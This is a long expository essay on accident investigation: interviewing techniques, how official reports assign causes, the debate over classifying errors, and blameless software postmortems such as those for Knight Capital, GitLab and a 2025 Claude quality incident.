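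Researchers have tested the cognitive interview much more rigorously than the critical decision method, by comparing it with ordinary interviews about events whose details the researchers knew. The original meta-analysis covered 55 comparisons and nearly 2,500 interviewees. Those given a cognitive interview reported many more correct details (*d* = 0.87) and somewhat more incorrect ones (*d* = 0.28). Of the details reported, 85 percent were correct in the cognitive interviews and 82 percent in the others.

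For example, suppose a witness gives 40 details in an ordinary interview, 33 right and 7 wrong. In a cognitive interview, the same witness might give 60 details, 51 right and 9 wrong. The investigator gets 18 more correct details but also two more errors. That is usually worthwhile, but one of the extra errors could be about the time of an alarm on which the whole reconstruction depends.

In *The Cognitive Interview*, Memon, Meissner and Fraser (2010) reviewed 25 years of research and again found a large increase in correct details and a small increase in errors. Interviewees were no more likely to make up details. Newer, modified versions of the interview did not change the size of the effects, and older adults seemed to benefit more than younger ones.

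Horry and colleagues (2020) suggest that errors increase along with correct details because people may lower their standard for what is worth saying and report memories they would otherwise have kept to themselves. If so, an investigator could ask how sure the person is of each important detail and check the uncertain ones first. Horry and colleagues studied a version that witnesses complete by themselves, which also tends to produce more correct and incorrect details. It could be practical after an accident with many witnesses, because they could all write down their memories before talking to one another.

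Most of this research involved people who watched a short event, often on film, and had no part in causing it. Workplace accidents can develop over hours, and the witnesses may have made some of the decisions that led to them. The experiments also measured memory for things that researchers could check, such as what a person in a film was wearing. Good results on these measures don't show that the interview helps people accurately recall what they believed or why they acted.

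### Combining the two after an accident

The cognitive interview suits anyone who was present, including a bystander who made no decisions. The critical decision method needs someone who was doing the work, and the interviewer asks what the details meant to that person. An investigator who used only the cognitive interview might learn that a gauge read 70 percent but not why this was reassuring, while the critical decision method alone might produce a thoughtful explanation based on a faulty memory.

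The techniques combine well because both begin with an uninterrupted account. Klein and MacGregor drew on eyewitness research by Geiselman and Fisher to explain why going over an incident from several points in time helps people remember it. An investigator could begin with the cognitive interview's instructions, build the timeline, and then use the probes at each decision point.

Investigators should ask "what if" questions last, if at all, because these questions produce counterfactuals, which can increase hindsight bias. For example, an investigator might ask what the person would do differently with hindsight. The answer may help prevent another accident, but the investigator should keep it separate from the evidence about what the person knew at the time.

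The wording of a question can matter a great deal, as an invented case shows. A tank at a chemical plant overflowed at 2:40 a.m. because its level gauge had stuck at 70 percent. A second gauge, on another screen, showed the tank filling. An investigator who has seen both readings asks the night operator, "Why didn't you check the second gauge?" The operator says, "I was tired, I suppose. I should have." The admission sounds candid, and the investigator records fatigue as a cause.

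But the operator could tell from the question which gauge mattered and that they should have looked at it. The interviewer also asked for a reason for not looking, although the operator may never have decided not to look. Tiredness is a plausible reason for almost any lapse on a night shift.

Suppose the investigator instead says, "Take me back to ten past two. What were you doing?" The operator was filling in a permit for a welding crew and glancing at the main screen. The investigator asks what the 70 percent reading meant, and the operator says the supply pump must have stopped, as it had twice that week, and that someone from the pump station would normally call about it. The investigator waits until then to ask, "What did you know about the second gauge that night?" The operator thought it was still out of service for calibration.

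The investigator can check nearly all of this. The permit may have a time on it, the pump's log will show whether it stopped twice that week, and maintenance records will show when the second gauge returned to service and whether anyone told the night shift. Any contradiction between the records and the operator's account is important too. Neutral questions produce answers that an investigator can test, though they don't guarantee honest ones. Facilitators of software failure reviews avoid "why didn't you" questions for similar reasons.

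Asking "Why not?" is less harmful when the interviewee has raised the option first. The probes in Brown and colleagues' guide include asking why people did not take other actions they had considered. An operator who says "I thought about stopping the inflow" can reasonably explain why they decided against it.

### What people cannot or will not say

Even a careful interviewer can't get a reliable answer from someone who doesn't know the answer. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. About 40 percent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 percent the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, people talked about the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position. They were sincere, but they had no direct knowledge of what had influenced them, so they gave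 a reason that seemed sensible.

Experts running a plant may know the reasons for their deliberate decisions better than people choosing stockings know theirs. But Klein and MacGregor found it harder to get commanders to name the cues behind quick decisions based on recognition than behind decisions they had had time to think about. An expert who doesn't mention a cue may still have used it, so investigators should trust people's reports of what they were trying to do more than their reports of which cue prompted a split-second reaction.

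People involved in an accident also know how it ended, which can distort their memory of what they suspected. What someone said or did at the time is better evidence. If an operator claims to have suspected a leak, the investigator can ask whom they told, what they did about it, and whether a colleague remembers the conversation.

Memory also fades, so it is better to interview people early. Klein and MacGregor looked for incidents from the previous three months but found that memories of dramatic incidents seemed good even after a year or more, partly because people had kept thinking and talking about them. But someone who has told a story many times may tell it fluently because they remember the telling, and colleagues may have added details or explanations. The researchers who studied the infusion device interviewed the surgical team within hours, which avoided much of this problem.

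People who fear punishment have a reason to withhold what they do remember. Much expert knowledge involves departures from official procedure. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by counting the floors she could see of the downtown buildings. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., she expected that pilots wouldn't take off until after lunch. The rule worked well for her, but no formal procedure would include it. A forecaster would probably be happy to describe such a rule to a researcher who admired her skill, but after a crash she might tell an investigator only that she had followed the manual.

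An interviewer can reduce this problem by telling people at the start who will see their answers and how they may be used. Promising confidentiality that a court or employer can override would be dishonest, and once people found out, they would have good reason to say less next time. Interviewing colleagues who weren't on duty also helps, because they have less to lose and can say whether a shortcut was normal practice.

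### Replaying the recording

Showing people a recording of the incident can help them remember it. The recording establishes the order and timing of events, which people often get wrong, and reproduces sounds and images that a cognitive interview asks them to imagine. A pilot who hears a pause on a cockpit tape may remember looking down at a chart. The recording also limits how far a person's later explanation can depart from what they said and did.

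But a recording can change a memory as well as revive it. A wall-mounted camera captures everything in view, including a warning light that the operator never looked at. After watching the light come on in the recording, the operator may "remember" seeing it at the time, or feel foolish and make up a reason for ignoring it. A head-mounted camera gives a view closer to the operator's own, but it records where the head was pointing, not what the operator noticed.

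The investigator should get the person's own account before showing them the recording, and keep an unchanged copy of that account. The two can then watch the recording in short stretches, stopping before each decision so the investigator can ask what the person was attending to and expected to happen next. If the answers differ from the first account, the investigator should keep both versions, because the difference may be a correction or something the person learned only from the recording.

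## What studies of real investigations show

Critics such as Woods and Cook say that after a failure, the search for causes tends to stop once it reaches someone at the sharp end. Researchers have tested this claim by reading investigators' manuals, interviewing investigators, and counting the causes listed in official reports. Much of what they found supports the criticism, but a count of causes in major American reports contradicts its simplest form.

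### The assumptions in investigation manuals

Investigators need some idea of how accidents happen before they can decide what evidence to collect. Researchers call this idea an accident model. An investigator who thinks of an accident as a chain of events will look for what failed. One who thinks that normal conditions can become dangerous in combination will also examine parts that worked as designed.

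*What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight investigation manuals. All eight used "complex linear" models, in which several causes combine but each still leads step by step to the accident. The manuals generally covered people, technology, organization and information, so they didn't direct investigators only to the operator. Lundberg and colleagues concluded that the causes investigators find reflect the model they start with. Each cause typically becomes a specific problem to fix, so dangers that arise when every part is working normally get little attention.

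Accident models have also changed over time. *Safer Systems*, an article on safety training, describes how safety professionals in the 1970s mostly saw accidents as uncontrolled releases of energy and tried to stop the energy from building up. From the 1980s they increasingly pointed to what people had done wrong or failed to do, though the accidents themselves had presumably changed much less than the explanations.

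A manual shows what investigators are supposed to do, which may differ from what they do. Strömgren, Bergqvist and Andersson evaluated nine investigation methods and had the impression that investigators usually pick a method without much thought. The choice may not matter much. Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, compared the national boards that investigate rail accidents in three Scandinavian countries. Two boards consistently used a formal method and the third used no particular method, yet all three divided their attention between the front line, management and regulators in similar proportions.

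Three boards are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that investigators' assumptions come more from their careers than from manuals. Most of these investigators had technical or operational backgrounds, such as driving or maintaining trains, and none of the boards routinely brought in a specialist in psychology or human factors. Cedergren and Petersen think the investigators concentrated on what they knew best.

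### Where the search for causes stops

An investigator can always ask "why?" once more. Jens Rasmussen, one of the researchers behind the "new view", described three points at which investigators stop in practice:

1. They run out of information and can't follow the causes any further.
2. They reach a familiar kind of abnormal event that seems a reasonable explanation.
3. They reach a cause for which they have a cure.

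Reaching one of these points doesn't mean the investigator has found the most important cause. An operator's mistake often meets both the second and third conditions, because everyone knows that people make mistakes and an organization can always offer more training. Misleading records can make stopping there seem even more reasonable. *Unreliable numbers*, an article on errors and device design, points out that when a device mishandles a user's correction, the log shows the wrong result as what the user entered. An investigator who trusts that log will see an operator error and little reason to look further.

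For *What you find is not always what you fix*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2010) interviewed 22 Swedish investigators from several fields. Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", meaning causes for which investigators could find a remedy that was practical at the time. The reasons for stopping there were mostly similar to the organizational problems that contribute to accidents, and had less to do with flawed thinking. According to a summary by Ben Hutchinson, investigators had trouble reaching everyone they needed to talk to, especially outside their own company. Managers also disliked criticism, which made it harder to examine management's part in an accident.

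The aviation safety magazine HindSight lists similar pressures on investigators in Swedish air traffic services. Some recommendations were uncomfortable for the organization or for the investigator's relationships. Investigators also kept to subjects they understood and to remedies they knew would work.

Limited resources probably make this worse. *The context and habits of accident investigation practices* (Rollenhagen, Westerlund and colleagues, 2010), a survey of 108 Swedish investigators, found that respondents considered their staffing rather scarce and made too little use of existing risk analyses and audits. None of the three Scandinavian boards had more than four dedicated rail investigators.

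Incident reports may omit causes that nobody in the organization can fix. The Human Diver's *Stop Rules*, a post by a safety trainer, describes a construction company whose client often pressed it to deliver, which led to errors and accidents. The trainer asked whether the company's incident reports ever mentioned the client, and they did not.

Hopkins's advice to choose causes that somebody can control could justify leaving the client out, since the company can't control its client. But the company could still record the pressure, and someone else might be able to act on it. If investigators leave out everything their employer can't fix, anyone who later adds up the causes from many reports will count only the ones those employers could fix, and may miss the ones that mattered most.

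### Counting the causes in official reports

Cedergren and Petersen studied 35 rail accident reports that the three Scandinavian boards issued in 2008 and 2009. They read the analysis section of each report sentence by sentence and marked everything it described as contributing to the accident, 1,576 items in all. Depending on the country, 68 to 78 percent of the items concerned equipment, physical processes or the actions of front-line staff, 19 to 27 percent concerned company management, and only 3 to 5 percent concerned regulators, government or relations between organizations.

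About three-quarters of the items described a departure from what the investigators expected, such as a driver who "should have made sure" that the brakes were working. This supports the critics, but the front-line category also includes items such as broken wheels, so the figures don't mean that the boards blamed staff for 70 percent of what went wrong.

Holloway and Johnson's *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents* tests the claim that investigators stop once they find someone to blame. The two researchers separately classified the causes that the NTSB formally stated in all 114 major accident reports it adopted from 1996 to 2004. Both attributed about half of the causes to organizations and just under a third to individuals. The ranges in the table show where their classifications differed.

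| Type of accident | Reports | Causes attributed to individuals | Causes attributed to organizations | Reports naming individuals but no organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 30 | 42–43% | 44–47% | 9 |
| Rail | 28 | 30–36% | 48–54% | 3–5 |
| Highway | 21 | 31–36% | 42–44% | 0 |
| Marine | 16 | 24–29% | 51–54% | 2–3 |
| Pipeline | 11 | 9–21% | 68–71% | 0 |
| Hazardous materials | 8 | 14% | 67–71% | 0 |

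Only 15 or 16 of the 114 reports named individuals without naming any organization, while 33 to 40 named organizations but no individuals. In major NTSB investigations in those years, investigators did not usually stop at the first person they could blame. They came closest to doing so in aviation, which accounts for more than half of the reports that named only individuals.

The critics have a better argument in the NTSB's distinction between a "probable cause" and "contributing" factors. Holloway and Johnson published the full breakdown only for highway accidents. In those accidents, human error made up 43 to 45 percent of the probable causes but only 17 to 22 percent of the contributing factors. Companies and regulators together made up 34 to 39 percent of the probable causes and 48 to 51 percent of the contributing factors. In one report, the probable cause was that a bus driver fell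 asleep after a "deliberate failure to obtain adequate rest", and the report listed the bus company's poor oversight as a contributing factor. The investigators had looked beyond the driver but still gave his or her failure the more prominent place, much as Aeronautica Civil did with the pilots at Cali.

American rail reports attributed about half of their causes to organizations, compared with 22 to 32 percent in the Scandinavian ones. Part of this gap probably arises because Holloway and Johnson counted the causes named in the American reports' formal conclusions, while Cedergren and Petersen counted sentences in the Scandinavian reports. An investigator may write twenty sentences about a broken wheel and one about the maintenance budget, then name each once in the formal conclusion. Holloway and Johnson also left out the NTSB's shorter accident briefs, and investigators may have had less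 time to look for organizational causes in those cases.

Neither study can show whether the investigators were right, because nobody has a true list of causes to compare with the reports. The reports also show what investigators emphasized but not how they reasoned. If a report doesn't mention the regulator, the investigators may have examined it and found nothing, or they may never have considered it.

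An investigation can name an organization as a cause without telling a second story. In January 2025, a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB presented its findings on January 27, 2026. Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Systemic Failures’* reports that the probable causes included the FAA's placement of a helicopter route that nearly crossed a runway approach, its failure to evaluate its routes regularly, and its "failure to act on recommendations" about the risk. The route's placement helps explain how the two aircraft came to collide. The two failures are omissions, and naming them doesn't explain why people at the agency did what they did.

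The same day, the board's chair, Homendy (2026), said that human error in complex systems "isn't a cause; it's a consequence". This is good advice to keep looking for the conditions behind an error, but an error that results from poor conditions can still cause a crash.

### From causes to remedies

In *Olycksutredning och sedan?* ("Accident investigation, and then?"), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues (2012) report from their interviews that investigators based their recommendations only partly on which causes mattered most, and partly on how easily they could think of something concrete to propose. The manuals gave them strong support for analyzing accidents and writing reports, but less for designing remedies and following them up.

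The people who receive a recommendation can often reject it. Investigators described recipients who objected to the cost, didn't want to follow the rules, demanded a stronger justification or didn't consider safety very important. Lundberg and colleagues point out that even a balanced investigation can lead to one-sided changes if certain kinds of remedy are never accepted. Retraining and policy reminders are easier to accept because they are cheap and concrete and don't require anyone to redesign equipment or hire staff.

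Health care investigations seem especially likely to end with such remedies. According to *It's time to step it up*, an article on these investigations, earlier research found that investigators consistently attributed accidents to deviations from a norm shortly before the event. An investigator who finds that a nurse departed from a procedure will naturally recommend reminding nurses to follow it, even if it is impractical on a busy ward.

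Some health services have replaced root cause analysis, a structured review that works back from the harm to its causes, with reviews of the wider system. In *Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care*, an interview study, all the participants considered the new reviews more robust, partly because the recommendations could help the whole organization and not just one team. Some participants, mostly clinicians and managers who didn't conduct reviews, thought the new approach might not account adequately for human error. These opinions about the quality of investigations don't show that fewer patients came to harm.

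National boards can direct their recommendations higher up. After the Washington collision, the NTSB issued 33 recommendations to the FAA and eight to the Army, on matters such as route design and collision avoidance technology (*Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*). But the board cannot require anyone to adopt its recommendations, and it listed the FAA's failure to act on earlier ones among the causes of the collision.

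### The dispute over classifying errors

To find out whether a problem is becoming more common, someone has to describe many accidents in the same terms, because the second story of one accident can't show a trend. Psychologists have tried to do this since at least 1962. That year, according to Read and colleagues, Payne and Altman divided errors into those of perceiving, processing information and responding.

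The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) is a widely used scheme based on Reason's Swiss cheese model. Wolters Kluwer (2026), a company that sells safety software, describes the HFACS levels as unsafe acts at the front line, the preconditions for those acts, deficiencies in line management, and flawed decisions higher in the organization. Analysts can read finished accident reports, assign each human factor to a category, and compare the totals across years or types of flying.

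Researchers who classify errors start from the large share of accidents that involve people, which is 70 to 80 percent in civil and military aviation according to *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, an early HFACS study. The study also notes that accidents due solely to mechanical failure have declined markedly over 40 years. Shappell, Detwiler and colleagues (2006) say in *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents* that earlier research had shown HFACS to be reliable for identifying general trends. Without comparable data like this, an airline that trained its crews to communicate better would struggle to tell whether communication errors had become rarer.

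Dekker replies in *Doctors Are More Dangerous Than Gun Owners* that categories such as "poor decision" and "failure to prioritize attention" only rename the errors they are meant to explain. Wolters Kluwer illustrates HFACS with Colgan Air Flight 3407, whose crew chatted while taxiing in 2009, breaking a rule against nonessential conversation at critical stages of a flight. An analyst could classify this as a violation, but the label wouldn't explain why the conversation seemed acceptable to the pilots or show how many other crews talk the same way and land safely.

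Aviation authorities now teach some of this criticism. CAA New Zealand's *Traps for investigators* warns that a conclusion of "pilot error" gives only the illusion of a cause. *M5 Systems Investigations*, a set of training slides from the International Civil Aviation Organization, cautions that labels such as "loss of situation awareness" may hide a lot.

Dekker's best evidence is a trial by Erik Hollnagel and René Amalberti of a method for counting errors. Pairs of psychologists and air traffic controllers watched controllers at work and recorded the errors they saw. The two groups recorded substantially different numbers and kinds of errors, and very few errors appeared on both lists. The controllers being watched said both groups were wrong, because many of the "errors" were deliberate ways of managing problems that the observers hadn't noticed or understood.

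That trial tested a different scheme on live work, so it doesn't show that HFACS is unreliable when analysts apply it to written reports. People can agree well on broad categories. When a second person coded about a third of the Scandinavian rail reports, the two coders picked out 80 percent of the same passages and agreed on the level of 96 percent of those. But agreement may only reflect a shared bias, as with the anesthesiologists who reviewed malpractice claims. HFACS totals also depend on where the original investigators stopped. If investigators begin to examine management more closely, management failures will appear to increase even if managers are no worse.

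The title of Dekker's article comes from a deliberately absurd calculation. It divides as many as 98,000 deaths a year from medical error by 700,000 American doctors, and 1,500 accidental shootings by 80 million gun owners. By this measure, a doctor is about 7,500 times as dangerous as a gun owner. The comparison ignores exposure, since doctors treat sick people all day while most guns are idle most of the time. It is a good argument against careless counting, but a more careful count would adjust for that difference.

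Dekker argues that errors exist only because specialists have agreed on ways of seeing them, not as objective facts. Investigators can recognize that a category is a poor explanation without accepting this view, and they would lose useful information if they stopped counting altogether. For example, accident records showed that the B-17 had a disproportionate number of crash landings, though Chapanis had to examine the cockpit to find out why.

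## Blameless reviews of software failures

Software companies usually investigate their own failures, often with help from the engineers who were involved. Many write up the results in what they call a blameless postmortem, which means they assume good intentions and do not punish people for describing their part. The practice draws heavily on the work of Woods, Cook and Dekker, and Woods and Cook later studied how companies were using it.

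### From Etsy to Google

John Allspaw, an engineer at the online marketplace Etsy, made the case for these reviews in a 2012 essay, *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. He described a cycle that begins when a company punishes an engineer for an outage. Other engineers learn to keep quiet about details, so managers know less about how the work is actually done, faults go unnoticed, and errors become more likely. At Etsy, engineers could say what they had done, seen, expected and assumed "without fear of punishment or retribution". Allspaw denied that this excused them from accountability, because Etsy expected them to help prevent a repeat. He wanted a "just culture", a term hospitals and airlines use for protecting people who make honest errors, but not those whose conduct is judged reckless or malicious.

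Allspaw's essay has no data on whether the cycle occurs. He also repeats the strong form of local rationality, which doesn't fit slips like the one that caused the 2017 GitLab failure, one of the best-known in software.

Google spread the idea further in a 2016 book on site reliability engineering, the job of keeping large online services running. The chapter on reviews, *Postmortem Culture*, cites Allspaw and tells writers to assume that everyone "did the right thing with the information they had", to find the root causes, and to make sure that preventive actions follow. In his introduction to Etsy's own guide for people who run the meetings (Etsy, 2016), Allspaw warned that the urge to find a root cause is "seductive" and said that a review should be for learning first and fixing second. A Google reviewer would therefore check whether the root cause is deep enough, while an Etsy facilitator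 would try to stop the group from settling on one.

In March 2017 about 20 people, including teams from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange company IEX and Ohio State University, met in New York to compare incidents and the reviews that followed. The resulting report by Woods, Cook, Allspaw and their partners, SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA*, is named after a storm that stranded many of the participants. It is the most candid of these documents about how the reviews go in practice.

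### How a review runs

Google's teams decide in advance which events require a review. Common triggers include any loss of data, downtime beyond a set length, and a failure that the monitoring missed. Another is when an on-call engineer has to step in, such as to undo a release, even if users noticed little. Setting the criteria beforehand makes it harder for a manager to order a review only when the result was embarrassing. Etsy's *Blameless problem solving* describes a looser test, in which the company reviews significant incidents whose outcome surprised people.

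One or two people then build a timeline from computer logs, chat messages and interviews. Chat is especially useful because it preserves what engineers told one another before they knew the answer, whereas nobody routinely records what they say aloud. Collecting this evidence can interfere with engineers' work. At one company in the SNAFUcatchers workshop, a program recorded every command that engineers typed on a server, partly to supply timelines for later reviews. When the logging system clogged during an incident, each command hung while the program tried to record it, and even listing files took minutes.

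The meeting takes place a few days or weeks after the event and lasts about an hour, with five to more than 50 people. A facilitator presents the timeline, and the participants fill in what they did and what they were thinking. In an example Allspaw based on real notes from a meeting at Etsy, an engineer called Phil had caused a nine-minute outage and apologized, saying he just hadn't been paying attention. The group was ready to write down "engineer error", but the facilitator asked Phil to go back to the moments before he released the code.

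Phil said that two colleagues had approved the change, and that he had then waited for the automatic tests and looked at the results page. He put the page up on the big screen. He read the number of failed tests as zero, and a colleague read it as eight. When he enlarged the text, he saw that it was an eight. The small italic font put slashes through its zeros, so the two digits looked alike. The facilitator asked who else had first seen a zero, and most people raised their hands. They already knew the right answer, and hindsight would have tempted them to say they had seen an eight all along, so the show of hands is fairly good evidence that the page was misleading.

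At another Etsy meeting, the facilitator asked each engineer to draw how they thought the system worked. Together the drawings gave a fuller picture than any one engineer could have drawn, and the exercise led people to say what they were unsure about.

At Google, a postmortem covers the incident, its impact, what people did about it, the root causes and the follow-up actions. Senior engineers check the draft before it goes to a wider audience and into an archive. Some teams hold reading clubs for old postmortems, and new engineers may take part in a re-enactment of a past outage called the Wheel of Misfortune. A newcomer who doesn't know the cause has to search for it much as the original team did, which is hard to experience by reading a postmortem.

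Follow-up actions can be as small as changing a font. Facilitators told the workshop that pressure to produce them sometimes cuts the timeline and the analysis short. One company therefore holds two meetings about ten days apart and leaves all discussion of fixes to the second.

### Knight Capital and the eighth server

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its software sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, gave the official account in a legal order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

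The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched the old function on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers. On the eighth, the setting started Power Peg, which kept sending orders after customers' orders were complete because of the 2005 change.

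Allspaw went through the SEC's order almost line by line in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), also on Kitchen Soap, and ended with questions he would have asked the engineers. The table pairs some of the SEC's findings with his related questions.

| Safeguard the SEC found missing | What Allspaw wanted to know |
|---|---|
| A second technician to check that every server had the new code | What made the engineer confident that all eight had it? Was it a dashboard, an alert or something else? |
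| Monitoring that made use of 97 automatic emails about the error, sent before the market opened | Had such emails come before? Did people trust them, and did they say enough to act on? |
| Guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market | What signals made removing the new code look like a possible repair? |
| Automatic limits on the orders leaving the program and on the firm's total exposure | What gave Knight confidence in its systems when it designed them? |

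The emails were a cue that stood out only afterwards. Each mentioned an error, "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC called them a potential opportunity to fix the problem. Nobody can judge how good that opportunity was without knowing how many similar emails arrived on mornings when nothing went wrong.

Knight's attempted repair is even easier to judge unfairly. While looking for the fault, its staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made things worse because the older software on those servers also contained Power Peg. Undoing the latest change is a standard response when new software misbehaves. Google describes an engineer who rolled back a release after it took down a critical service. The outage ended after four minutes, and he received two bonuses and applause from thousands of colleagues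 in 2014. A reviewer who praises his decision and condemns Knight's should be able to name something Knight's engineers knew at the time that made removing the code a bad idea.

Allspaw argued that the SEC's order could not help explain the accident or prevent another. He was right that it doesn't explain why the technician missed a server or why nobody noticed. But its list of safeguards is useful for prevention, because an automatic limit on the firm's exposure would have reduced the loss regardless of why the technician missed the server.

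Allspaw also objected that phrases such as "reasonably designed" are empty because people apply them only after seeing the outcome. That criticism is fair for some findings, but not for the one about financial limits. In November 2010, the SEC had adopted a rule requiring such limits. Knight already shut down some of one trading group's strategies automatically when they exceeded their limits, and other groups at the firm had written procedures for releasing code. These standards existed before the accident, and a reader who defended the SEC's rule made part of this point in the comments on Allspaw's post.

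Cook also commented, but raised a different objection. He thought Allspaw assumed that an unbiased account was possible, when no investigator can escape hindsight. A regulator finds broken regulations because it looks for them. By the same reasoning, an engineer running a review will tend to find misleading dashboards.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, according to an SEC press release (2013). In 2013 Allspaw accepted that the SEC had only been doing its job. Allspaw (2019) later called the order effectively a case study of what a review should *not* look like. This is less fair, since the SEC was enforcing a rule, not writing a postmortem.

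### GitLab deletes its database in public

GitLab runs a website where programmers store and work on code. On the night of January 31, 2017, one of its engineers deleted most of the live database. InfoQ's *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com* (2017) reported that the company announced this on Twitter with a link to its working notes. GitLab also streamed the recovery on YouTube, to about 5,000 viewers at its peak.

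GitLab (2017) published a first account the next day, while it was still restoring data. Heavy traffic, partly from spammers, had stopped the live database from copying itself to a standby server. An engineer, "team-member-1", wiped the standby to start the copy again, but the copying program hung without a useful message. It was waiting for the live server, which is normal, but GitLab's instructions didn't make this clear. It was about 11 p.m. where the engineer was, he had said earlier that he was going to stop for the night, and he was getting frustrated. He thought the existing data directory might be blocking the copy, so he deleted it. A second or two later, he noticed that he had run the command on the live server. About 4.5 gigabytes of around 300 remained.

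GitLab then found that none of its five backup and copying methods was working reliably. Nine days later, its full *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explained that the daily backup had failed each time because it used the wrong version of the database software. The system emailed warnings, but the receiving mail server rejected them. GitLab recovered from a copy that team-member-1 had happened to make by hand about six hours earlier for a test. Without it, the company would have lost almost 24 hours of data. It still lost changes to roughly 5,000 projects, about 5,000 comments and about 700 new user accounts.

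The engineer's decision to clear the standby again made sense given what he knew. Typing the command on the wrong machine was a slip, so the useful question is what made the two machines easy to confuse. GitLab planned, among other changes, to make the command prompt show more clearly which server an engineer was using. This remedy is much like the rubber wheel that Chapanis attached to a control in the B-17.

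The full postmortem is more thorough than the first account but leaves out the late hour and the frustration. In it, GitLab also uses the "five whys", a technique of asking why repeatedly. GitLab's first answer is that someone deleted the live data by accident. It then asks why anyone was deleting data at all, and the answers lead through the stalled copying to an abuse report by an internet troll. It never asks in this series why the engineer was on the wrong server. The change to the command prompt shows that GitLab had thought about that problem, but a chain of whys follows only one line of causes at a time.

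GitLab's public notes originally included the engineer's name. He had added it himself and didn't mind, but the company decided to remove names in future because other people might. So many readers asked how he was that GitLab published *How is team-member-1 doing?* (2017) in March.

### Two reviews from 2025

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude AI models complained that the answers were getting worse. Some suspected that the company was deliberately saving computing power. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a log of the incident, records that the company had identified the causes by September 12 and published a postmortem on September 17. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* summarizes the three separate faults. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality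 responses more often than it should have.

Anthropic's delay in investigating faults that affected Claude looks bad once the dates are known. According to a notice quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025), one fault affected a small percentage of requests to one model from August 5 to September 4, and got worse from August 29. Another lasted from August 26 to September 5. But the quality of a language model's answers varies even without a fault, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that the trouble at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic began investigating when complaints became more frequent and persistent in late August. To decide whether it should have started sooner, a reviewer would need to know how many such complaints arrive in a month with no faults.

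Anthropic also stated, in a passage Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Blameless reviews assume that the staff meant well, but these customers were asking about the company's intentions, and a company's own postmortem can't settle that question for people who already distrust the company. The technical detail helps somewhat, because outsiders can compare three dated faults with their own experience more easily than they can a bare denial.

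The second review, GitLab's *Incident Review*, attributes GitLab's outage on December 5, 2025, to a failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. The review also records that GitLab's staff lost access to their own dashboards and to the runbooks that explain what to do in an emergency. GitLab could do little about Cloudflare's failure, but it could do something about this second problem. One of the teams in the SNAFUcatchers workshop had the same problem when a faulty update broke its web servers and its monitoring tools, which depended on the same software.

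GitLab's review leaves the length of the outage uncertain. It lists a total of 25 minutes, but its start and end times are 46 minutes apart, and its summary puts the time users had no access at 27 minutes. Each figure may be right for some definition of an outage, so anyone comparing outages across companies would need to know which definition each company used.

### Do the reviews make software more reliable?

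Google says "with confidence" that it has fewer outages thanks to its postmortem culture, but gives no figures. Google's later workbook, in a chapter also called *Postmortem Culture*, bases a similar claim on the company's "experience". Google could be right, but the improvements it made to its software, tests and monitoring over the same years could also have reduced outages. A useful test would compare teams that adopted the reviews early with similar teams that adopted them late.

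DORA, a long-running research program now part of Google, surveys software workers about their team's culture and performance. Teams that report an open, trusting culture tend to report better results. However, the same people answer both sets of questions, and it is easier to be relaxed about blame on a team where little goes wrong.

The VOID, a public collection of software incident reports, lets researchers study how companies explain their failures. It contains only what companies chose to publish, so it can't show how often failures happen or whether reviews make them rarer. Summaries in such collections also lose detail. BYU SE's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31*, an entry in a different database, attributes GitLab's data loss to heavy load and an engineer who thought he was on the other server. That explanation leaves out the silent copying program.

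Academic work has mostly examined how organizations conduct reviews. *Learning From Software Failures* (Anandayuvaraj, Singla and colleagues, 2025), a case study at a national space research center, notes that the adoption and effectiveness of postmortems vary widely. The engineers at the SNAFUcatchers workshop all agreed that the reviews led to technical and organizational improvements, but they were experienced and came from companies that had already invested in the practice.

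Very little of this evidence measures whether software became more reliable after a company began holding blameless reviews. Comparing the number of incidents reported before and after would not be enough, because people who no longer fear punishment may report more of them, and a successful review program could look like a failure for its first year or two. Researchers would do better to count events that are hard to hide, such as long public outages, and to allow for growth in traffic and changes to the software.

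### Blame without names

Leaving out a name does not by itself produce a second story. "An engineer ran the wrong command" protects the engineer but explains no more than the same sentence with a name. *Counterfactual Thinking About Accidents and the Human Error Fallacy* (Moore, Morris and Sim, 1998) argues from three studies that when people imagine how an accident could have gone differently, they tend to change what a person did, and then choose remedies aimed at people. This may explain why reviews so easily stop at the engineer's action, since it is as easy to imagine an unnamed engineer acting differently as a named one.

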